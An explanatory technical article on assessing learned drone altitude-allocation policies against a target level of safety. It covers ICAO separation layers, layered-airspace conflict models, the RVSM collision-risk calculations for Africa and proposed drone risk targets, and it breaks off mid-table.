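# Certifying learned altitude-allocation policies for urban drones against a target level of safety

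## What is an altitude-allocation policy, and what is separation meant to do?

An altitude-allocation policy, or allocator, is a rule that determines the height at which each drone in a stretch of airspace flies and when it changes height. The simplest allocators are fixed tables that put, for example, northbound drones at one height and eastbound drones at the next. Researchers have begun to replace these tables with policies that a computer learns from simulated traffic, hoping to fit more drones safely into the shallow band of air above a city. An aviation authority would have to approve a learned policy before it could direct real drones. Aviation has an established process for approving rules that keep aircraft apart, in which analysts estimate how often aircraft would collide under the rule, compare the estimate with a limit, and defend the comparison in writing.

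The target level of safety (TLS) is the highest rate of accidents from a stated cause that an authority accepts, usually per flight hour. A separation rule passes if the estimated collision rate under it is below the target. A safety case is a written, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. If either changes, for instance because traffic doubles, the argument has to be made again.

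### From conflict to collision

Suppose two delivery drones are flying over the same suburb. Drone A is cruising east at 70 m. Drone B is cruising at 110 m and is about to descend through A's height to a customer's garden. The rules require the two to stay at least 50 m apart horizontally or 20 m apart vertically. These minima are invented, but the heights were used in a real test. *U-space separation management service* (Claramunt Puchol, Chuquitarco Jiménez et al.) describes trials with 14 drones near Valencia, including one test in which the drones flew in layers at 30, 70 and 110 m.

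Half a minute before the paths cross, tracking software projects both forward and predicts that B will pass 15 m from A at the same height. This is a conflict, a predicted loss of separation. Separation has not yet been lost, and B can prevent the loss by delaying its descent by a few seconds. The Valencia software computed how far apart two drones would be at their closest point and how long they would take to get there. If the distance was below the minimum and the time was below a threshold, it raised an alert.

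If nobody acts, the drones come within 50 m horizontally and 20 m vertically at the same time, which is a loss of separation (some papers call it an intrusion). If they then pass within a much smaller fixed distance, they have had a near mid-air collision, or NMAC. A collision is contact between the drones. Simulation studies commonly count NMACs instead of collisions, because contact is very rare and depends on the drones' shape and orientation, which most traffic simulators leave out.

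Most conflicts never become losses of separation, and most losses of separation end without a collision. The proportions depend on the angles and speeds at which drones meet and on how anyone reacts, so a policy that halves the number of conflicts may not halve the number of collisions.

ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, describes separation minima in its operational concept for air traffic management as the smallest displacements that keep the risk of collision acceptable. The 50 m in the example is therefore mostly an allowance for slightly wrong position reports, late radio messages and gusts that push the drone sideways, so the right minimum depends on how good the equipment is. Claramunt Puchol and colleagues built a system that recalculated the minima during flight as positioning and communications got worse, and tested it by injecting position errors, lost messages and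 delays. They argue that the few fixed minima of crewed aviation suit airliners, which perform alike and fly simple paths. A fixed minimum for drones would give every flight the room that the most demanding one needs.

### Three layers of conflict management

ICAO divides collision prevention into three layers of protection. Strategic conflict management organises the airspace, balances demand against capacity and sequences flights so that few conflicts arise. For drones, its main tool is strategic deconfliction, which removes conflicts between flight plans before take-off. Separation provision keeps aircraft at least the minimum distance apart during flight by repeatedly detecting conflicts, working out solutions, carrying them out and monitoring whether they worked. Collision avoidance is the last resort once separation has failed.

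In the example, strategic deconfliction would have shifted B's delivery by a minute so that A and B never came near each other. Separation provision would hold B at 95 m until A had passed. Collision avoidance would make B swerve in the last few seconds.

ICAO does not count collision avoidance systems, the last layer, when calculating the level of safety of separation provision. ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003) reports that people had sometimes proposed reducing separation standards to justify the cost of avoidance equipment, which the concept rejects. The avoidance system must also work when separation provision has failed, so it cannot rely on the same components. If an authority follows this convention, the developer of an allocator that provides separation cannot cite the drone's sensors to compensate for the allocator's weaknesses.

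It is not obvious whether an allocator provides separation. ICAO counts the organisation of airspace as strategic, and *Safety Optimization of a Layered Airspace Structure with Supervised Learning* (Caranti, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) likewise treats airspace structure as a first layer of protection against conflicts. A height assigned before take-off is clearly strategic in this sense. But ICAO uses "strategic" to mean "in advance of tactical", and it describes a continuum that extends past departure. An allocator is still acting more or less strategically if it moves B to an emptier layer because traffic is building up two kilometres ahead, but it is providing separation if it holds B at 95 m because A is coming.

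Published learned policies exist at both ends of this range. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Improve Airspace Structuring in an Urban Environment* presents a policy that sets how many layers each direction of travel receives. Groot, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring using Reinforcement Learning*, study a policy for vertical manoeuvres in flight. A strategic measure must be shown to reduce conflicts to a number that separation provision can handle, while separation provision must be shown to keep the aircraft apart. An allocator that does some of each would presumably have to meet both requirements.

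### Why layered airspace has fewer conflicts

Layered airspace reserves each altitude band for certain headings, speeds or kinds of flight. *Constrained Urban Airspace Design for Large-Scale Drone-Based Delivery Traffic* describes a typical city version, with separate layers for traffic heading roughly north, east, south and west, each covering a quarter of the compass.

The clearest explanation of why altitude layers help comes from work on airliners. In *Three-dimensional conflict count models for unstructured and layered airspace designs*, Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2018) start by calculating the number of conflicts at any moment as the number of possible pairs of aircraft times the average probability that a pair is in conflict. Layers reduce both factors.

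Aircraft cruising in different layers cannot conflict if the layers are at least the vertical separation minimum apart, so layering reduces the number of pairs that can. N aircraft at one height form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If they are spread evenly over L layers, they form N(N/L − 1)/2 pairs within the same layer. For 80 drones, eight layers reduce the number from 3,160 to 360.

The probability per pair falls because aircraft in the same layer fly in similar directions and so close on each other slowly. In level flight the probability is

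p = 2 · S · E(Vr) · t / A

where S is the horizontal minimum, E(Vr) the average relative speed, t the time over which the software looks ahead and A the area of the airspace. If all aircraft fly at speed V, with headings spread evenly over a range α (in radians), then

E(Vr) = (8V/α) · (1 − (2/α) · sin(α/2)).

When two drones fly at the same speed V, their relative speed averages about 1.27V if headings can be in any direction and about 0.26V if headings are limited to a 45-degree range. For drones flying at 10 m/s, that average would be nearly 13 m/s in mixed traffic and under 3 m/s in a layer sorted by heading.

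Sunil and colleagues checked the formulas against simulations of about three million flights. They kept the number of levels fixed and narrowed the range of headings allowed on each level from 360 degrees to 180, 90 and 45. Conflicts between cruising aircraft fell by 28%, 63% and 79%, close to the predicted 27%, 60% and 80%. Even without a heading rule, fixed levels cut total conflicts by 35.5% at the highest traffic density, compared with letting aircraft cruise at any height. This reduction is smaller than counting pairs of aircraft might suggest, because aircraft that choose their own heights are already spread out vertically. All these figures count conflicts before anyone resolves them, so they measure how many the airspace design leaves for separation provision to handle. They do not directly give a collision rate.

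Climbing and descending aircraft get neither benefit. A drone descending from 110 m passes through every layer below, so it can conflict with traffic in all of them. That traffic flies in every direction, so the average closing speed is again 1.27V, before counting the drone's vertical speed. In the simulations, narrowing the heading range reduced conflicts between cruising aircraft but left the number involving climbing or descending aircraft unchanged. With 45-degree layers, the latter made up 77.8% of all conflicts.

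That percentage should not be applied to drones. The simulated airliners climbed at less than six degrees, while many drones can climb vertically. In the 45-degree design, steeper climbs produced fewer conflicts overall because aircraft spent less time between levels. But drone trips are short, so climb and descent take up more of each trip, and where buildings confine drones to the streets, turning a corner can itself require a change of layer. The mechanism should still hold for drones, even if the percentage is quite different.

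Designers have tried to set aside separate airspace for this vertical traffic. *Short-Term Guidance Algorithm on a Drone Road System* (2025) describes a scheme in which drones cruise in "through" layers and shift to "turn" layers before turning left or right. *Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) presents as typical a design with a transition layer between a north–south layer and an east–west layer. Drones hover or adjust their height in the transition layer when they change direction. *Sphereabout* (2025) agrees that sorting drones by heading makes constrained city airspace safer, but argues that work on this approach has not studied how to resolve conflicts at intersections, and that requiring drones to reach a particular altitude before turning makes trips too inefficient.

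Adding layers also brings diminishing returns. *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (2023) simulated one, three and five layers, with each drone choosing its layer by its direction of travel, and found that collision risk fell less with the second increase than with the first. Extra layers do not enlarge the take-off and landing areas, which remained the bottleneck, and every drone spends time and energy reaching and leaving its layer. The trade-off is sharper for an allocator that reassigns drones in flight, because a drone must climb or descend each time the allocator improves the sorting, and the layers do not separate it from other traffic while it does so.

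### How a policy learns

Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error. At each step the program receives a state, a set of numbers that describes the situation, such as the positions and speeds of nearby drones. It outputs an action, such as climb, descend or stay. It then receives a reward, a score that the designers specified in advance, perhaps with a large deduction for a loss of separation and a small one for each change of height. The policy is the mapping from states to actions, now usually a neural network, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers over many simulated flights so that the total reward rises. Training takes place in simulation because an untrained policy performs badly and its mistakes there do no harm. Developers can then freeze the policy, meaning they stop adjusting it, so that the version that flies is the version they tested.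 Freezing does not restrict what the policy may output in situations that training never covered, so some designers add hand-written checks. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Improve Airspace Structuring in an Urban Environment*, the action is the number of layers for each direction. If the learned output leaves some direction without a layer, a final check overwrites the last layer to let that traffic in.

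### How delivery drones keep apart in late 2026

Commercial drones that share airspace today rely mainly on strategic deconfliction, in which operators tell each other which volumes of air they intend to use and when, and resolve any overlap, often before departure. The digital services that provide it are called UTM (uncrewed aircraft system traffic management), or U-space in the European Union. *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2*, a NASA report (Wing, Lacher and colleagues, 2025), finds that automation has advanced at the two ends of ICAO's scheme but left a gap in the middle. UTM covers the strategic layer. Detect-and-avoid equipment covers the last moments before a collision, using current positions and tracks but no information about the other aircraft's intended route. The middle layer is separation provision, which human controllers supply to airliners.

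The busiest American example on record is in the suburbs of Dallas, where the delivery companies Flytrex and Wing fly over the same neighbourhoods. *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (sUAS News, 2026), a Flytrex press release, reports that the two made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace in January and February 2026. At one of the two sites, a Wing facility is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. The companies exchange flight intent automatically under an industry standard, ASTM F3548-21, as part of a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) evaluation that had 17 participating service providers and operators in January. Flytrex reports that the system deconflicted every planned operation, with "zero airspace conflicts". This is mainly evidence about plans, as the release gives no measurements of how close the drones came to one another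 in the air.

Companies disagree about how much deconfliction planning alone can achieve. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that Wing and the helicopter manufacturer Robinson differ on strategic versus dynamic (in-flight) deconfliction, and that the industry regards the FAA's forthcoming Part 108 rule as key to growth. Skypuzzler, which has an obvious commercial interest in the question, says the "digital air traffic controller" it is developing could supply the in-flight deconfliction that drones will need beyond today's relatively low densities, according to Aviation Week's *Skypuzzler Targets Tactical Deconfliction As Drone Ops Scale*.

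The NASA report suggests that separation provision is needed for efficiency at least as much as for safety. It interprets ICAO as saying that strategic measures could keep the collision risk acceptable without any separation provision, but that the airspace would be used less and less efficiently as demand grew, because plans made in advance have to leave generous margins. On that view, the case for allocating altitudes in flight depends on how dense the traffic becomes. The report also identifies a regulatory gap that would affect an allocator that changed drones' heights in flight to keep them apart. As of July 2025, American regulations offered no basis for authorising operators to rely on automation for separation.

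## How is the vertical collision risk of airliners calculated, and against what target?

Airliners already fly in layers called flight levels. Controllers used to keep aircraft above flight level 290 (about 29,000 ft) 2,000 ft apart vertically. Authorities then approved the Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (RVSM), which cut this to 1,000 ft between flight levels 290 and 410 and opened new levels between the old ones. Because RVSM also brought aircraft closer together, analysts estimated beforehand how many collisions it would allow.

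In *Pre Implementation Collision Risk Assessment for RVSM in the Africa Indian Ocean*, Moek and Smeltink (2005) of NLR, the Dutch national aerospace laboratory, assessed a plan to introduce RVSM across 53 African and Indian Ocean states in September 2006. They found that ordinary inaccuracy in holding height would cause few enough collisions to meet its target. Once they added mistakes, such as aircraft cruising at the wrong level, the estimate exceeded the target by a factor of 13 on one method and about 70 on another.

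### Where the targets come from

RVSM has two targets for vertical collision risk, both measured in fatal accidents per flight hour. Total risk, which covers every cause, must stay below 5 × 10⁻⁹. Technical risk must stay below 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. It covers only collisions in which the controller assigns the right level, the pilot flies it and the equipment works normally, but small height errors still bring two aircraft to the same height.

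A collision between two aircraft counts as two accidents, so the total target allows one collision in 400 million flight hours, and the technical target one in 800 million. If aircraft in a region flew a million hours a year at these flight levels and only just met the total target, there would be an average of one vertical collision every 400 years.

The African programme took both figures from ICAO's standards for air traffic services and its RVSM manual. The larger is ICAO's target for mid-air collisions en route, which *Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, part of a safety-assessment manual, gives as 5 × 10⁻⁹ per dimension. Collisions from loss of vertical spacing, sideways spacing and spacing along the route each have this allowance, for a total of 15 × 10⁻⁹. The manual also finds many gaps and inconsistencies in the targets for other kinds of accident and other phases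 of flight, which it addresses by deriving a consistent set from accident records and risk estimates. In this sense, a TLS is a decision about how much a particular cause may contribute to the risk of flying.

Safety analysts call this division risk budgeting. An authority sets a total, divides it among causes, and requires each part of the system to stay within its share. In RVSM, technical risk may take up at most half of the vertical allowance. Analysts add technical risk to the risk from all other causes and compare the sum with 5 × 10⁻⁹, so if altimeters perform better than required, the risk from mistakes can exceed half of the allowance.

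ICAO then converts the technical share into a requirement on equipment. Its specification allows a probability of at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ that two aircraft assigned to adjacent levels are at the same height. ICAO uses this figure to derive limits on the proportion of flying time that aircraft may spend more than 300, 500 or 650 ft from their assigned level. An airline or manufacturer can check its aircraft against limits of this kind without knowing anything about the traffic.

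Risk budgets can also be inconsistent. In *Radar Inaccuracies and Mid-Air Collision Risk*, Peter Brooker of Cranfield University (2004) reviewed the safety targets for en-route airspace where controllers separate aircraft by radar, and judged the existing target level of safety (TLS) over-cautious. Brooker argued that consistent risk budgeting would set the "radar TLS" at 1 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flying hour. That rate also agrees with guidance from the Joint Aviation Authorities, a former European regulatory body, on system failures that lead to catastrophic accidents.

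Brooker's figure is a fifth of the total RVSM target, but it is not necessarily stricter, because it covers a narrower set of causes. Brooker proposed it as a relaxation of the radar target then in force. Two targets are comparable only if they cover the same causes, which is also worth checking for any proposed drone target.

### How height errors become vertical overlap

Collisions between airliners are too rare to count, so analysts calculate the risk instead. They measure the ordinary errors that aircraft make in holding their position, count how often aircraft pass one another, and calculate how often an error and a passing would coincide. The British analyst P. G. Reich developed this approach in the 1960s while studying how closely aircraft could fly across the North Atlantic. It is still in use. For example, Dong (2010) applied a Reich model to the spacing of parallel routes, and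 Moek and Smeltink used vertical models that an ICAO panel had developed by 1988.

The calculation starts with the errors of a single aircraft:

total vertical error = altimetry system error + flight technical error

Total vertical error is the height at which the aircraft actually flies minus the height assigned to it. Altimetry system error is the actual height minus the height on the display. The crew cannot see this error, because the instrument they would check is the one that is wrong. Flight technical error is the displayed height minus the assigned height, and it arises because pilots and autopilots do not hold a level perfectly. Suppose an aircraft assigned to 35,000 ft displays 35,030 ft but is really at 34,980 ft. Its altimetry system error is −50 ft, its flight technical error is +30 ft and its total vertical error is −20 ft. (Heights here are pressure altitudes, which all aircraft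 at these levels use.)

Measuring altimetry system error takes special ground stations or portable GPS units. Africa had no such stations, so Moek and Smeltink used European measurements, arguing that an approved aircraft holds its height equally well wherever it flies. They gave each of more than 60 groups of aircraft its own error distribution and weighted the groups by their share of flying time. Some types have a consistent bias. Airbus A330s flew on average 47 ft higher than their displays showed, and the two groups of Boeing 747-400s flew 56 and 61 ft lower. For a few types that had no measurements and did very little of the flying, Moek and Smeltink assumed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 81.7 ft.

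Flight technical error is hard to observe directly because nobody routinely records the displayed height. The analysts instead used the height that the aircraft's transponder sends to the ground. They modelled its difference from the assigned height as a double exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that thin out more slowly than a bell curve's. The standard deviation was 39.8 ft, again from European data. They then combined the two kinds of error, which they assumed to be independent, into a single distribution of total vertical error.

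Now take two aircraft assigned to levels a distance S apart. If the upper one has an error z₁ and the lower one an error z₂, the actual vertical distance between them is S + z₁ − z₂. They are in vertical overlap when that distance, in either direction, is no more than the height of an aircraft, λz. If f is the distribution of total vertical error, the vertical overlap probability is approximately

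Pz(S) ≈ 2 · λz · ∫ f(z) · f(S + z) dz

The integral adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of two height errors that would close the gap. The upper aircraft might be 500 ft too low and the lower one 500 ft too high, or one might be off by 900 ft and the other by 100 ft. For S = 1,000 ft and an average aircraft height of 49 ft, Moek and Smeltink obtained a probability of 1.61 × 10⁻⁸, just inside ICAO's limit. At that probability, two aircraft flying at adjacent levels for two years would be at the same height for a total of about one second.

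The probability of vertical overlap multiplies everything else in the technical estimate, and it is hard to determine. Errors large enough to use up 1,000 ft are so rare that their estimated frequency depends on the shape of the fitted curve. For example, the curve fitted to the African fleet implies that aircraft would spend 12.8 millionths of their time more than 500 ft from their level, against a limit of 3.5 millionths. They would also exceed the limit for 650 ft. Yet they would spend only half the permitted time between 950 and 1,050 ft away, which is the better guide to overlap at 1,000 ft. Moek and Smeltink attribute this discrepancy to ICAO having derived its limits from one family of curves, while real errors follow another.

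Moek and Smeltink later repeated the exercise in *Revised Pre-Implementation Collision Risk Assessment for RVSM in the Africa Indian Ocean* (2007) and put the overlap probability at 1.0 × 10⁻⁹, about 15 times lower than their earlier estimate. The estimate fell because they replaced a cautious approximation, used to combine the errors within and between individual airframes, with a numerical calculation, not because aircraft were holding height better. If anything, new measurements tended to push the estimate up.

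### From overlap to accidents per flight hour

Two aircraft at the same height collide only if they also overlap horizontally. Passing frequency is how often per flight hour an aircraft overlaps horizontally with another at an adjacent level. For aircraft on the same route, it equals n · Py(0), where n is how often two aircraft at adjacent levels reach the same point along the route, and Py(0) is the probability that they are then also within an aircraft's width of each other sideways.

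The full formula for aircraft that meet head-on is

N = 2 · Pz(S) · Py(0) · n · K

where K is a geometry factor:

K = 1 + vy/(2V) + (λxy/λz) · vz/(2V)

The 2 at the front counts each collision as two accidents. The other symbols, with the values from the 2005 assessment, are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Expected fatal accidents per flight hour | 1.35 × 10⁻⁹ |
| S | Vertical separation minimum | 1,000 ft |
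| Pz(S) | Vertical overlap probability for aircraft assigned to levels S apart | 1.61 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Py(0) | Probability of sideways overlap for aircraft on the same route | 0.106 |
| n | Passings along the route per flight hour, counted as head-on passings | 0.384 |
| K | Geometry factor | 1.027 |
| V | Average ground speed | 466 knots |
| vy | Average sideways speed of one aircraft relative to the other | 20 knots |
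| vz | Average relative vertical speed of a pair that has lost its vertical separation | 1.5 knots |
| λxy | Diameter of the upright cylinder that represents an aircraft | 169 ft |
| λz | Height of that cylinder | 49 ft |

The geometry factor covers the different ways a collision can begin. Two airliners approaching head-on close at 932 knots, so they overlap lengthwise for only about a fifth of a second. At the speeds in the table, a sideways overlap lasts about 10 seconds and a vertical overlap about 39 seconds. In nearly every collision, therefore, the aircraft already overlap sideways and vertically when their noses meet. The 1 in the formula for K represents these collisions. The second term adds collisions in which the sideways overlap begins last, during that fifth of a second, and the third adds those in which the vertical overlap begins last. Together, these two terms raise the risk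 by less than 3%.

Moek and Smeltink estimated n from records of when flights passed reporting points and at what level. ICAO's manual asks for an annual average over the three neighbouring control centres with the highest passing frequency, so that averaging in quieter airspace does not hide a busy area. In Africa these were Kano, N'Djamena and Brazzaville. N'Djamena had 0.58 passings per flight hour. Johannesburg had 0.017, but its records were very incomplete. Most of the passings were head-on. Aircraft on crossing routes so rarely pass directly above one another that the analysts counted passings within five nautical miles and scaled the number down. They then converted the result into the number of head-on passings that would carry the same risk.

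The sideways term, Py(0), rises as navigation becomes more accurate, because more aircraft fly exactly on the centre line, where a height error is most likely to be fatal. It is 0.049 when aircraft navigate by radio beacons, with a typical sideways error of 0.3 nautical miles, and 0.237 when they all navigate by satellite, with a typical error of 0.06 miles. The analysts assumed that satellite navigation accounted for half the flying time, which gave 0.106. Pilots can offset this effect by flying slightly to one side of the route, but the assessment did not account for that.

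Putting the numbers in gives

N = 2 × (1.61 × 10⁻⁸) × 0.106 × 0.384 × 1.027 = 1.35 × 10⁻⁹

The last three factors multiply to about 0.042 per flight hour. At that rate, aircraft in the region would pass directly above or below one another roughly once for every 25 hours flown, and each time they would have to maintain the 1,000 ft vertical separation to avoid a collision.

In this formula, each passing counts once, although it involves two aircraft. Moek and Smeltink's 2007 revision also quotes a ceiling of 0.145 for passing frequency when vertical overlap is at its limit of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. Those two numbers multiply to the technical target of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ only if one leaves out the factor of two, so the ceiling apparently counts each passing twice, once for each aircraft. If each passing were counted once, the ceiling would be about half as high.

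The 2005 estimate of 1.35 × 10⁻⁹ met the technical target by a factor of about 1.9. Moek and Smeltink guessed, "very crudely", that gaps in the traffic records could have put passing frequency out by up to a factor of two, and an underestimate that large would have pushed the result just over the target. They considered the margin sufficient. In their favour, they had counted passings at the old levels, and RVSM would spread the same traffic over more levels. The choice about navigation mattered just as much. If every aircraft had navigated by satellite, the same formula would have given roughly 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the region would have missed the technical target too.

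### Adding mistakes

Total risk includes events that take an aircraft far from its level, which technical risk leaves out. A controller may clear an aircraft to a level that another already occupies. A pilot may climb past the assigned level, or descend through several levels without clearance after losing cabin pressure. Turbulence, faulty equipment and unidentified military aircraft can have similar effects.

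Moek and Smeltink divided such events into three kinds because each kind endangers other aircraft for a different length of time. In the first, an aircraft strays far from its level without simply moving to another one. In the second, it climbs or descends through a level without proper clearance. In the third, it levels off at the wrong level and stays there.

The data on large height deviations came from monthly reports by African states, which listed seven in about 204,000 flight hours between September 2004 and May 2005. One happened in an emergency descent, and the analysts treated it as a crossing of a level. The other six changed the estimate drastically. In one, an aircraft flew 700 ft from its level for 50 minutes. In another, an aircraft with faulty equipment flew 1,700 ft from its level for 20 minutes. Under the normal distribution of errors, deviations of that size and duration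 would almost never occur.

To represent straying aircraft, the analysts added a second, much wider curve to the distribution of flight technical error. They tried four versions, which gave overlap probabilities between 18 × 10⁻⁸ and 42.3 × 10⁻⁸, or 11 to 25 times ICAO's limit. With the highest version, the combined risk from straying and normal errors was 35.4 × 10⁻⁹. That figure rests on only half a dozen reports, but even the lowest version would have given about 15 × 10⁻⁹, three times the target for all causes.

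For the other two kinds of event, the analysts used airmiss reports, which describe aircraft coming too close to each other. The 2003 reports included 21 relevant vertical incidents. The analysts had flight hours only for the areas where 12 of these happened, about 241,000 hours in a year. Adding the emergency descent to these 12 gave ten crossings of a level and three stays at a wrong level.

The three stays were far more dangerous than the ten crossings. An aircraft that crosses a level at 15 knots, or about 1,500 ft per minute, is in vertical overlap with traffic there for about four seconds. Each aircraft that wrongly levelled off stayed for an estimated 15 minutes. The analysts took the probability of vertical overlap between two aircraft at the same level to be 0.10, because small height errors keep them apart most of the time. Each stay therefore counted as 90 seconds of overlap.

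In formulas, with T for total flight hours, the overlap probability due to crossings is

Pz = (number of crossings × 2λz / vertical speed) / T

and the overlap probability due to stays at a wrong level is

Pz = (number of stays × average duration × Pz(0)) / T

where Pz(0) is the overlap probability for aircraft at the same level. Each result takes the place of Pz(S) in the main formula, and everything else stays as before. Moek and Smeltink call this the conventional method. It treats an error as something that happens at random, whatever other traffic is nearby.

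That is plausible for turbulence or a faulty altimeter. It is less plausible for a controller's mistake, which often involves a second aircraft from the start. If a clearance to a new level is wrong, it is usually wrong because somebody else is there. The analysts therefore made a second calculation, the conditional method, for crossings and wrong levels. It starts from incidents in which two aircraft lost separation, or would have done without action, and multiplies their rate by the probability that such a pair collides:

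N = 2 · (number of incidents / T) · Pcond

For two aircraft flying head-on at the same level on the same route, Pcond is close to Py(0) · Pz(0), or about 1 in 94. For an aircraft crossing the level of oncoming traffic, it is about 1 in 1,800.

The two methods gave these results, in fatal accidents per billion flight hours (so the target is 5):

| Source of risk | Conventional method | Conditional method |
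|---|---|---|
| Straying from a level, including normal errors | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| Crossing a level without clearance | 3.75 | 41.8 |
| Cruising at a wrong level | 26.05 | 265.4 |
| Total | 65.2 | 342.6 |

Straying contributes the most risk under the conventional method, although the risk from aircraft flying at wrong levels is by itself five times the target. Under the conditional method, wrong levels account for most of the risk. If nobody intervened, a region flying a million hours a year at these levels could expect a collision about every 31 years by the conventional estimate and every six years by the conditional one.

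The tenfold difference for wrong levels arises because the two methods count encounters differently. The conventional method multiplies 15 minutes at a wrong level by 0.384 passings per hour, which gives a stray aircraft about a one-in-ten chance of meeting an opposing one. The conditional method counts one encounter per incident, because each report describes one. The conditional method seems better for this kind of data. An aircraft that spends 15 minutes alone at a wrong level is unlikely to generate an airmiss report, so the reported incidents are mostly those in which another aircraft was present. Multiplying them by the chance of an encounter therefore understates the risk. Moek and Smeltink accept that the conventional method may underestimate the risk where errors and traffic are correlated.

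Both methods assume that nobody intervenes to prevent a collision, so they overestimate the number of collisions. None of the 21 incidents ended in a collision, and airborne collision avoidance equipment played a part in 19 of them. The analysts left this equipment out of the calculation, as ICAO's convention requires. They also assumed no intervention by controllers, because most of the region had no radar for noticing an error in time.

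Missing reports, however, bias the risk estimates downward. Several states sent empty forms or no forms at all. The states' reports of height deviations included no controller errors, while the airmiss reports listed controllers' proficiency and poor coordination as the main causes. Moek and Smeltink concluded that incidents were probably going unreported and that the total was an underestimate. They warned that better reporting would at first raise the estimated risk.

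They also used the target to calculate how many flight hours would make all 21 incidents acceptable under the more lenient conventional method. Even if the risk from straying fell to twice the technical risk, the areas concerned would have needed about 5.2 million flight hours a year. Just over half of those areas had usable records, and together they had about 241,000.

### What happened next in Africa

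RVSM did not start in September 2006 as planned. A year later, Moek and Smeltink published their revised assessment, based mainly on 2006 data. Technical risk had fallen to 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹, about one-ninetieth of its target. Total risk had also fallen, to 15.4 × 10⁻⁹, but was still three times its target.

Much of this improvement is doubtful. About 70% of the fall in total risk since 2005 came from the risk of straying, which dropped to almost nothing. This happened because states had reported only two height deviations between June 2005 and December 2006, neither of them relevant, and because the analysts decided that the older reports no longer represented the region. They also distrusted the new figures, suspecting serious under-reporting. Airmiss reports for 2006 described 27 vertical events in the same band of airspace.

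Passing frequency, n, had also fallen from 0.384 to 0.124, mainly because N'Djamena's records contained far fewer head-on passings. The analysts could not explain why. About 60% of the flight hours in the incident calculation came from an outside estimate for Cape Town and Johannesburg. Without those two areas, the total risk would have been nearly three times higher, at about 43 × 10⁻⁹.

However, one change in the revision raised the estimated risk by increasing the overlap probability for aircraft at the same level from 0.10 to 0.45, in line with values used in Europe and over the North Atlantic. With that value, the 2005 figure for wrong levels under the conventional method would have been about 117 × 10⁻⁹ instead of 26 × 10⁻⁹. The revision did not repeat the conditional method, so there is no revised figure to compare with its estimate of 342.6 × 10⁻⁹.

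Moek and Smeltink recommended doing at least one more assessment, using 2007 data, before RVSM began. In both their studies, the aircraft held height well enough. The conclusion depended on how often people made mistakes, and the records of those mistakes were the weakest data in the calculation.

### The assumptions

The calculation depends on these assumptions:

1. For aircraft on the same route, the probability of overlap in all three dimensions is the product of the probabilities for each dimension. On crossing routes, it is the vertical probability times the horizontal one.
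2. An aircraft's height errors do not depend on its horizontal position or on how accurately it navigates.
3. One aircraft's height and navigation errors do not depend on those of any other aircraft.
4. Altimetry system error and flight technical error do not depend on each other.
5. Approved aircraft hold their height equally well in every region, so measurements from one region are valid in another.
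6. The fitted error curves remain accurate for very large errors, where there are few or no observations.
7. Aircraft keep broadly to fixed routes and levels, so past traffic records show how often they pass one another.
8. The new separation rule does not make passings more frequent than they were under the old one.
9. An annual average over the three busiest neighbouring control centres adequately represents how often aircraft are exposed to risk.
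10. In the conventional method, large deviations and level errors happen regardless of what other traffic is nearby. The conditional method drops this assumption for crossings and wrong levels.
11. The reported incidents are complete and representative, and similar errors would occur just as often under the new rule.
12. After an error, neither controllers, pilots nor collision avoidance equipment prevent the collision.
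13. Upright cylinders of average size, moving at average speeds, adequately represent the real aircraft.

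## What risk target applies to urban drones, and has any drone traffic system been shown to meet one?

Aviation authorities have not agreed on a target level of safety for drones like the one RVSM had to meet. Proposed targets differ in size and in the accidents they cover, and some are measured in collisions while others are measured in deaths or injuries. Researchers have compared a few drone traffic systems with targets like these, but the main studies do not show that any system in operation meets one.

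### The proposals

The separation service tested near Valencia came from BUBBLES, a European research project. The project's summary in CORDIS, the EU's research database, *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, gives the target as 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ fatalities per flight hour. The BUBBLES team defined nine generic types of airspace sector by air and ground risk, and converted the target into a maximum collision rate for each scenario.

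In *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM*, Xue, Kuo and colleagues at NASA (2025) assumed a target of 10⁻⁷ collisions between drones per flight hour, without deriving it. They also tried two limits on injuries to people on the ground from such collisions, 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

The most official figures come from JARUS, a group of aviation authorities that drafts common rules for drones. Its Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA, is a procedure for approving drone flights that are too risky for the lightest rules but do not need full aircraft certification. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets a limit of 10⁻⁶ deaths on the ground per flight hour. Its limit for mid-air collisions is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour where pilots are mainly responsible for avoiding other aircraft, and 10⁻⁹ where air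 traffic control keeps aircraft apart. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, repeats all three figures in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

The two air-risk figures cover only collisions between a drone and a crewed aircraft. JARUS and EASA both leave drone-to-drone collisions to future revisions, and say only that they expect high-volume operators to have a way to deconflict their own fleets. NASA's drone-to-drone target equals the SORA figure for uncontrolled airspace, but it limits a different kind of accident.

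Engineers also borrow targets from the certification of aircraft systems, which requires more severe failures to be rarer. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) classes a collision involving several drones as catastrophic and limits it to 10⁻⁹ per hour, compared with 10⁻⁷ per hour for the uncontrolled crash of a single drone. The collision target is 100 times stricter than NASA's, although the mission is search and rescue over sparsely populated land, where fewer people are at risk.

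The table shows what each limit would permit in a year of heavy traffic. It assumes Xue and colleagues' illustrative traffic level of 10,000 operations an hour for 14 hours a day, or about 51 million flight hours a year if each operation lasts an hour.

| Source | Harm counted | Limit per flight hour | Permitted in 51 million flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
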